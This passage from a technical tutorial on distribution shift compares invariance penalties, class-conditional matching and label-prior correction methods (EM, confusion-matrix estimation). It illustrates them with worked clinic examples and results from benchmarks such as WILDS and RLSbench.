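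The clearest evidence about wrong conditions comes from photographs of toys. Lighting was strongly associated with the type of toy in training but unrelated to it in the test, and the environments contained different individual toys. The correct condition, which holds both class and environment fixed, gave 85.4% accuracy. Holding only the class fixed gave 79.7%, holding only the environment fixed gave 76.2%, and holding neither fixed gave 72.7%. ERM scored 65.5%, so even the wrong conditions helped when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was well chosen. But as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy with the environment-only condition fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct condition stayed level. This suggests that a simple check for any matching penalty is to train with several values of $\lambda$ and distrust a condition whose accuracy collapses at high values. Kaur and colleagues tuned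 these models on data that resembled the test environment, which makes such differences easier to see than they would be in practice.

Newer work confirms that combined shifts are hard, but it doesn't settle which condition to use. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models with 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Two shifts together usually did more harm than one, but when a hard shift was combined with easier ones, the effect of the hard one dominated. A method that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with others. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kaur and colleagues, because the theorem shows only that some failing dataset exists, and none of the 26 algorithms used class-conditional distribution matching. Simple alterations of the training images worked best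 overall. An altered image and its original are a known pair in Mahajan's sense, so this result mildly supports matching objects.

*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies a spurious feature that reverses while the features also become noisier. Its method learns weights that emphasize difficult examples within each environment, and applies them to both the prediction loss and a penalty similar to IRMv1's. In the hardest of three settings, accuracy in the worst group was 68.4%, against 60.5% when the penalty used unweighted losses. In the easiest, the gap was 3.2 points. These results are averages over three runs on synthetic data, and the method belongs to the IRM family, so they are weak evidence about matching. They do support applying weights to both the loss and the penalty, as with rebalancing.

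### Spurious features that pass

As the previous section noted, a spurious feature can meet even the right condition. This can happen because some attributes are unrecorded, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge, or because there are too few environments.

Suppose a scan yields two spurious measurements. Among ill patients they average 1 and 3 at the first hospital and 3 and 1 at the second. Among healthy patients both average 0, and the spread around these averages is the same everywhere. Each measurement fails class-conditional matching, but their sum passes because it averages 4 among ill patients at both hospitals. At a new hospital where the averages among ill patients are −2 and −1, the sum is lower for ill patients than for healthy ones, the reverse of the training pattern. A third training hospital with averages of 2 and 1 would have ruled out the sum, which would average 3 there instead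 of 4. In general, each extra environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, so with $d$ spurious measurements of this kind it takes $d+1$ environments to exclude every weighted sum. A neural network can use thousands of directions, but few datasets have even a dozen environments.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that matching can do much better when the correlations among the spurious features also vary randomly from one environment to the next. Its algorithm divides the environments into small batches. In the first batch, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose class-conditional variances and correlations agree across environments, and discards the rest. It then repeats the search among the remaining combinations with a fresh batch. A spurious combination that agrees by luck in one batch is unlikely to do so again in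 the next, so each round removes a fixed fraction of them. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, whereas ERM and IRM can still fail with as many environments as spurious dimensions. Training on all the environments at once allows them to jointly support a misleading solution.

The proof assumes a linear model, unlimited data in each environment and a known number of sound dimensions. Outside those assumptions, it still helps to keep some environments out of the matching penalty and check the discrepancy on them afterwards, because a combination that passed by luck will probably fail that check.

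Requiring invariance across many sources may also discard features that would have been useful in the new environment, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*. They add that methods of this type are often not the most accurate. Each added hospital has its own mix of severity, and with exact matching, one unusual hospital is enough to rule out a sound test. The paper also distinguishes features that are invariant across the training sources from features that remain invariant in the new environment, and inferring the second from the first requires an assumption.

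Rare classes make both errors more likely. Suppose a spurious mark appears on 90% of ill patients' files at one clinic and 80% at another. With ten ill patients from each, the standard error of the difference is 16 percentage points, too large to reliably detect the real difference of 10. The difference reaches two standard errors with about 100 ill patients per clinic, which requires 10,000 patients per clinic if 1% are ill.

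Small samples can also flatten the rare class. If a batch contains $n$ examples of a class from each environment, the squared difference between the two observed averages has an expected value of

$$(\text{true difference})^2+\frac{2\,\text{Var}}{n},$$

where Var is the variance of the output within the class. The second term penalizes any spread at all, including the spread that distinguishes clear cases from doubtful ones. With 10 ill and 90 healthy patients per clinic in a batch, it weighs nine times as heavily on the ill. A flexible network can reduce it by giving every ill patient in the training data nearly the same output. Drawing more examples of the rare class shrinks this term, and the bias correction from the previous section removes it on average. Shuffling the environment tags within each class shows how large a discrepancy chance alone produces, and there is no point in raising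 $\lambda$ to push the real one below that level.

### From symptom to cause

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists the one or two most likely and the check that would tell them apart. It assumes you have compared the method with ERM on the same data and tried a few values of $\lambda$.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs shrink towards a constant as $\lambda$ rises, but the order of examples hardly changes | The mix within a class differs, or the features cause the label | Test which distribution is stable for one trusted feature. If it is $P(Y\mid X)$, switch to IRM. If neither is, match within subtypes, or across a recorded attribute within each environment |
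| Accuracy falls in all environments, including the training ones | The penalty enforces a wrong condition | Remove the penalties one at a time, and reconsider how each attribute relates to the label |
| One class collapses: the model rarely predicts it, or gives all its examples the same output | Too few examples of that class per environment | Draw more of them in each batch, correct the bias in the discrepancy, and compare it with shuffled tags |
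| Results are almost the same as ERM's at every $\lambda$ | The environments differ too little for the penalty to register | Compare examples by the suspected attribute instead of by environment, or look for more varied environments |
| The discrepancy is near zero and training accuracy is high, but accuracy drops in a held-out environment | A spurious combination has passed | Measure the discrepancy on environments left out of the penalty, add environments, or collect known pairs |

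## Setting the class prior in use, and testing the finished predictor

Suppose training has worked, so the predictor uses the diagnostic test and ignores the lighting, the camera stamp and everything else that varies between clinics. Its probabilities still contain the class prior it was trained with, so they can be badly wrong at the next clinic. Luo and Ren make the general point that, under label shift, an invariant representation also needs a correction for the class proportions.

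### What a stable representation guarantees

Let $\Phi(X)$ have the same distribution within each class in the old environment $e$ and the new one $e'$, and let $w$ be a classifier trained in $e$. Wang and Veitch give its expected loss in the new environment as

$$R^{e'}(w\circ\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{P_{e'}(Y)}{P_e(Y)}\,L\big(Y,w(\Phi(X))\big)\right].$$

The new loss is at most the old loss times the largest ratio $P_{e'}(y)/P_e(y)$.

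The predictor that is correct at the 50% clinic has an average log loss of 0.400 among ill patients and 0.435 among healthy ones at every clinic. At a third clinic, where 2% of patients are ill, the bound allows its overall loss to rise from 0.418 to 0.82, but it only rises to 0.434. With the right prior, however, the same test gives a loss of 0.076, and even telling every patient that they have a 2% chance of illness gives 0.098. The bound limits only how much the predictor's loss rises from one clinic to another, so the predictor can stay within it and still be much worse than the best one for the new clinic.

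### The correction

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, call the remedy a well-known formula:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}\,P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(y')}{P_{\text{old}}(y')}\,P_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

For two classes, this adds the same constant to every log-odds, as derived earlier. At the third clinic the constant is $\ln(0.02/0.98)$, or −3.89. It lowers the predicted chance of illness from 82% to 8.4% after a positive test, and from 11% to 0.25% after a negative one.

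The prior to divide by is $P_{\text{old}}(y)$, the one built into the classifier's probabilities. After rebalancing, this is the reference prior, which is easy to confuse with the share of each class in the raw data. If the two-clinic model was trained with weights that make half the patients ill, the old prior for illness is 50%, even though 30% of the pooled patients were ill.

### Estimating the new prior without labels

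Often nobody knows how common the disease is at the new clinic, but the clinic can run the test on its patients. If a share $\pi$ of them is ill, the share of positive tests is $0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)$. Suppose 21.4% are positive. Then

$$\pi=\frac{0.214-0.2}{0.9-0.2}=0.02.$$

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes and any classifier, treated as a black box:

1. On labelled data that the classifier was not trained on, record $C_{ij}$, the share of cases where it predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$. This table is the *confusion matrix*.
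2. On the new, unlabelled data, record $\mu_i$, the share of cases where it predicts class $i$.
3. Solve the linear equations $Cw=\mu$. Each $w_j$ is the new share of class $j$ divided by its old share.

With the 50% clinic as the source, the equations are $0.45w_1+0.10w_0=0.214$ and $0.05w_1+0.40w_0=0.786$. The solution is $w_1=0.04$ and $w_0=1.96$, which gives 2% ill and 98% healthy. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate and its probabilities are badly scaled, provided the equations have a unique solution and every class in the new environment also occurs in the labelled data. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the method in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues already treated it as the standard method in 2002.

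The estimate is noisy when the disease is rare. With 1,000 new patients, the 2% estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and about one sample in seven would have fewer than 20% positive tests, which would make the estimated prevalence negative. Errors in the confusion matrix matter as much. If the true specificity is 0.81 instead of 0.80, the same 21.4% rate of positive tests implies a prevalence of 3.4%.

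Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using them, but the unclipped values are worth checking first. A positive rate of 19% among 1,000 patients could easily be chance. A rate of 17% would be 2.4 standard errors below the 20% minimum, which suggests that the test behaves differently at this clinic, so that $P(X\mid Y)$ has changed. Most such changes can't be detected from a single yes-or-no test, because any positive rate between 20% and 90% corresponds to some prevalence. At the hospital described earlier where most illness is mild, sensitivity is 0.75, so if half the patients are ill, 47.5% test positive. The formula with a sensitivity of 0.9 would give a prevalence of 39%. For a richer set of features, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the labelled data by the estimated $w$ and testing whether the weighted features have the same distribution as the new ones.

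Prior estimation also depends on first removing spurious features. Suppose a classifier relies on a mark that agreed with the diagnosis 90% of the time in training, but agrees only 10% of the time at a new clinic where 10% of patients are ill. The classifier labels 82% of patients as ill, which leads to an estimated prior of 90%. Correcting with that estimate would move every probability in the wrong direction.

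### The expectation-maximization method

Saerens and colleagues use the predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Their method is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some variables, here the labels, are missing:

1. Start with the old prior as the estimate of the new one.
2. Correct every new patient's probability with the formula above, using the current estimate.
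3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

At the third clinic the estimate starts at 50%. Step 2 leaves the probabilities at 0.818 for a positive test and 0.111 for a negative one. Since 21.4% of tests are positive and 78.6% are negative, the average probability is 26%, which becomes the new estimate. The next three rounds give 17%, 12% and 9%. The estimate is 4.5% after ten rounds and takes about fifty to get within 0.1 percentage points of 2%. Stopping early would therefore overestimate how common a rare disease is.

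Each round raises the likelihood of the new data. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the log-likelihood is concave, so the procedure can't stop at an inferior local maximum, as Saerens and colleagues had warned it might. EM can't return a negative share, so with 17% positive tests it would settle at zero without any warning. This is a reason to compute the confusion-matrix estimate as well.

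EM needs calibrated probabilities, which large neural networks often don't produce. The usual fix, *temperature scaling*, divides all the network's logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. Alexandari and colleagues found that this leaves the average prediction for each class biased, and that adding one fitted constant per class removes most of the error. With that adjustment, EM did better than the confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. They also recommend setting $P_{\text{old}}(y)$ to the average calibrated prediction on held-out data from the old environment, rather than to each class's share of the labels. If the two differ, EM estimates a shift even when nothing has changed. For a rebalanced model, the average should use the same class weights as training. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" confusion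 matrix, built from predicted probabilities, which makes the two families of methods more alike.

Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier with the estimated weights. Applying the formula to the existing outputs instead takes less compute and avoids the loss of the weights' effect when large networks are trained.

Saerens and colleagues tested both estimators on three medical datasets. They trained small networks on 50 cases of each class and applied them to data in which one class made up 20%.

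| Data | Estimated share, EM | Estimated share, confusion matrix | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, confusion matrix | Accuracy, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Accuracy is a poor way to judge these corrections, because always predicting the larger class would score 80%. The corrections gain eight or nine points, but on two of the three datasets even correction with the true prior stays below 80%, presumably because the networks had so little training data.

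Correcting the class prior when it hasn't changed does a little harm. To check for a change, Saerens and colleagues suggest a likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood from the new prior with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. In their artificial data, the test was significant in all ten runs at each changed prior and in none when the prior was the same. A change in $P(X\mid Y)$ can also make the test significant.

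### Adapting to the spurious feature as well

If unlabelled data can reveal a new class prior, they may also reveal how a spurious feature relates to the label in the new environment. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called test-time label-shift adaptation. Let $Z$ be the spurious attribute, such as the lighting of a photograph. The method treats the pair $(Y,Z)$ as a single label and assumes that $P(X\mid Y,Z)$ is fixed while $P(Y,Z)$ changes. A new association between lighting and disease is then a label-prior shift with four classes instead of two.

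Training fits a model of $P(Y,Z\mid X)$, with an offset for the frequency of each $(Y,Z)$ pair (as in the section on rebalancing) so that the model does not learn to infer the disease from the lighting. After calibration, EM estimates the new frequencies of the four pairs. The method uses these to correct the four predicted probabilities, then adds up those that share the same $Y$.

The 10% clinic shows why this can beat an invariant predictor. About 35% of patients with bright photographs and 24% of those with dim ones test positive there. By the formula for prevalence, 22% of the first group and 6% of the second are ill. A positive test therefore means a 56% chance of illness for a patient with a bright photograph and 21% for one with a dim photograph. The invariant predictor gives 33% for both because it ignores brightness, which is a clue to a patient's age at this clinic.

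Sun and colleagues trained on a version of Colored MNIST with a strong association between colour and label, then tested on 21 distributions running from that association to its reverse. They did the same with chest X-rays, predicting fluid around the lungs with sex as the spurious attribute. ERM got steadily worse as the association moved away from the training one, while invariant methods stayed level. The adapted model's performance formed a U across the test distributions, matching the invariant methods where attribute and label were unrelated and exceeding them everywhere else. Batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images were enough for the adaptation. On the X-rays, omitting the calibration step produced a large gap between the adapted model and one given the true frequencies.

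The results on four standard benchmarks are more mixed. "Balanced groups" means ERM on a subsample with the same number of examples of each pair, and "worst group" means the pair with the lowest accuracy. The worst-group figures for Sun and colleagues' model are from before adaptation.

| Data | Average: ERM | Average: balanced groups | Average: adapted | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: balanced groups | Worst group: unadapted |
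|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.9 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 93.2 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.7 | 72.2 | 82.6 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 76.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 88.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 |

Adaptation beat ERM on average accuracy only on Waterbirds, where the frequencies of the pairs changed most. On CivilComments it lost by three points, because ERM had specialized in the most common pair, which became even more common. Adaptation's gains come with lower accuracy on rare pairs. In Sun and colleagues' breakdown by group, adaptation reduced worst-group accuracy from 84.7% to 51.3% on CelebA and from 76.3% to 63.8% on MultiNLI. These drops follow from maximizing average accuracy, but few hospitals would accept them for a rare kind of patient.

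The choice between adaptation and invariance depends mostly on what data are available. Adaptation needs a batch of new cases and a record of $Z$ in training, whereas class-conditional matching needs neither. Sun and colleagues report that adaptation tolerates missing records of $Z$. Average accuracy holds up fairly well, but worst-group accuracy on CivilComments drops from 79.3% to 66.6% when 94% of the records are missing. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that some uses of an attribute such as sex are discouraged or forbidden, even if they would improve the predictions.

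### Without data from the new environment

When a predictor has to work from the first patient, the safest output is the likelihood ratio, which is the predicted odds divided by the old prior odds. A doctor who thinks that about 2% of patients are ill starts from odds of 1 to 49 and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 4.5 after a positive test, which gives a probability of 8.4%. People who don't want to do the arithmetic can use a short table of probabilities at several prevalences instead.

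If the system has to output a single probability, its documentation should state the reference prior used to compute it. Saerens and colleagues mention the *min-max* rule, which uses the prior at which the best predictor's loss is highest. For the diagnostic test and log loss, that prior is about 48% ill. The average loss is then the same in both classes, so by Wang and Veitch's expression it is 0.418 at every clinic, whatever the prevalence. That loss is guaranteed, but it is much higher than the 0.076 that was possible at the 2% clinic.

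A fixed decision threshold has the same problem as a fixed probability. If treatment is worthwhile above a 20% chance of illness, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 0.25 at the 50% clinic and 12.25 at the 2% clinic. A positive test is enough only at the 50% clinic.

### An acceptance test

Before anyone relies on the predictor, it should face class priors and spurious associations that it did not meet in training, in combination. One labelled test set can supply all the combinations, provided it has enough examples of each pair of label and spurious attribute:

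1. Keep at least one environment out of both training and tuning. Label its examples and record the suspected spurious attribute $Z$.
2. Choose class priors that cover the plausible range of use, such as 2%, 10% and 50%.
3. For each prior, weight the examples so that $Z$ relates to the label as in training, not at all, and in reverse. The weight of an example is the desired share of its pair $(y,z)$ divided by the actual share.
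4. Correct the predictor for the prior twice, once with the true value and once with an estimate made from the weighted inputs alone. The difference in loss is the cost of having to estimate.
5. Report the error rate in each class, the log loss and the calibration for every combination, next to those of ERM with the same correction and of a predictor that gives everyone the class prior.

The table applies this to two predictors and omits the case where $Z$ is unrelated to the label. One predictor uses only the diagnostic test, and the other also uses a mark that agreed with the diagnosis 90% of the time in training. Both use the correct prior in every row and call a patient ill when the predicted probability of illness exceeds one half.

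| Share ill | Mark agrees | Accuracy: test only | Accuracy: test and mark | Log loss: test only | Log loss: test and mark | Log loss: prior for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 85% | 90% | 0.418 | 0.218 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 10% | 85% | 10% | 0.418 | 1.254 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 96% | 0.225 | 0.118 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 0.225 | 0.654 | 0.325 |
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 98% | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.098 |
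| 2% | 10% | 98% | 98% | 0.076 | 0.214 | 0.098 |

In the last two rows, accuracy cannot distinguish the two predictors. Both classify every patient as healthy, so both score 98%, even when the mark that the second one relies on is reversed. Log loss does distinguish them, as it did IRMv1 and MRI-v1 on Colored MNIST. When the mark is reversed, the second predictor has a higher log loss at every prior than a prediction that uses no information about the patient.

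It is better to compute error rates per class at a fixed likelihood ratio, such as 1, than at a corrected probability of one half. The threshold of one half makes even the sound predictor miss every ill patient at the 10% clinic. At a likelihood ratio of 1, the sound predictor misses 10% of ill patients and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy ones in all six rows. The other predictor has error rates of 10% in both classes when the mark agrees and 90% when it is reversed.

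A calibration check groups the examples by corrected probability and compares each group's probability with its actual share of ill patients. At 10% prevalence with the mark reversed, the second predictor gives patients with a positive test and the mark an 82% chance of illness, but only 5% of them are ill. A regression of the label on the corrected log-odds helps to find the cause of such errors. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is not zero, the prior is wrong. A slope far from 1 points to a spurious feature, overconfidence or a changed mechanism.

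Weighting holds $P(X\mid Y,Z)$ fixed, so it can't simulate a new camera or a different mix of mild and severe cases. The estimate for a $(Y,Z)$ pair with ten examples is also mostly noise. Unweighted results from several real environments should be reported alongside the grid.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The validation environment's class prior can determine which penalty weight $\lambda$ scores best, for reasons unrelated to spurious features. In the two-clinic example, the IRMv1 predictors trained with no penalty and with a very large penalty differ only in their built-in prior, which is 30% ill for the first and 37% for the second. The unpenalized predictor does better when validated at the 10% clinic, scoring 0.298 against 0.342 (lower is better), and the penalized one does better at the 50% clinic, scoring 0.435 against 0.465. Someone tuning $\lambda$ at the 10% clinic would conclude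 that invariance hurts, while someone tuning it at the 50% clinic would conclude that it helps. After prior correction, the two predictors are the same.

So the class-prior correction should come before the comparison of penalty weights, and the comparison should use several class priors. It should also include validation data in which the spurious association differs from training, since otherwise low values of $\lambda$ will nearly always look best. The acceptance test then needs different environments, because the validation environments have already been used to choose $\lambda$.

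*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy in one validation environment may be a poor guide to accuracy in another. The paper uses iWildCam, a collection of photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, with different cameras for training, validation and testing. Two ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same training runs gave validation accuracies of 66.6% and 64.1%. On the test cameras the order reversed, with the first method reaching 68.6% and the second 69.0%.

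### Evidence from natural data

iWildCam is part of *WILDS* (2020) and the clearest case there of class shares that differ by site. Animal frequencies vary drastically between cameras, along with lighting, angle and vegetation. Irie and colleagues counted the species and found that half of the cameras had photographed fewer than five of the 182, and none more than 24. This is a serious obstacle to the repairs described above. Rebalancing within each camera would mean dividing by zero for most species, and class-conditional matching has nothing to compare when a species appears at only one of two cameras. Someone would have to pool cameras into larger environments first.

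The original baseline on iWildCam also illustrates the trouble with accuracy. Between familiar cameras and new ones, its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Macro F1 averages a measure of precision and recall over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Precision itself depends on class shares, so F1 scores from sites with different animals are not strictly comparable either. Camelyon17, also from WILDS, has balanced classes, so it can't be used to measure the effect of label-prior shift. Irie and colleagues note that no technique that uses environment labels had consistently improved on ERM in WILDS at that time.

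*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of prior correction. It compares 13 methods that adapt to unlabelled target data, using 14 datasets of images, text and tables with natural differences between source and target. Resampling the target to change its class shares by varying amounts gave 560 pairs of source and target. When the class shares changed little or not at all, the methods often beat a model trained on the source alone. When the shares changed severely, nearly all the methods, including those that match feature distributions, did worse than that model on the image datasets.

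Two additions to ordinary methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. One balances the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. The other estimates the target's class prior and corrects the final classifier to match. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class shares changed a lot, and they altered it by less than half a point when class shares stayed the same. Methods designed for changing class shares did worse than ordinary methods with these two additions. On text, the plain source model with a corrected prior performed best overall.

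This is encouraging because the correction helped even though $P(X\mid Y)$ was not exactly fixed in these data. But the changes in class shares were simulated, and all the adaptation methods saw unlabelled target data during training or before prediction, whereas IRM and class-conditional matching do not use such data. The benchmark therefore supports correcting the prior more than any particular way of learning the features. Garg and colleagues also found that choosing when to stop training by source accuracy instead of target accuracy changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

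*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports a more recent experiment with a design close to the acceptance test. It evaluates conformal prediction on iWildCam, once with the natural differences between cameras and once with an added random change in species frequencies, repeating each with ten random seeds. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, so the experiment does not inform the choice between IRM, rebalancing and matching. Running those three methods on iWildCam in the same two settings, with cameras pooled and priors corrected, would inform that choice.
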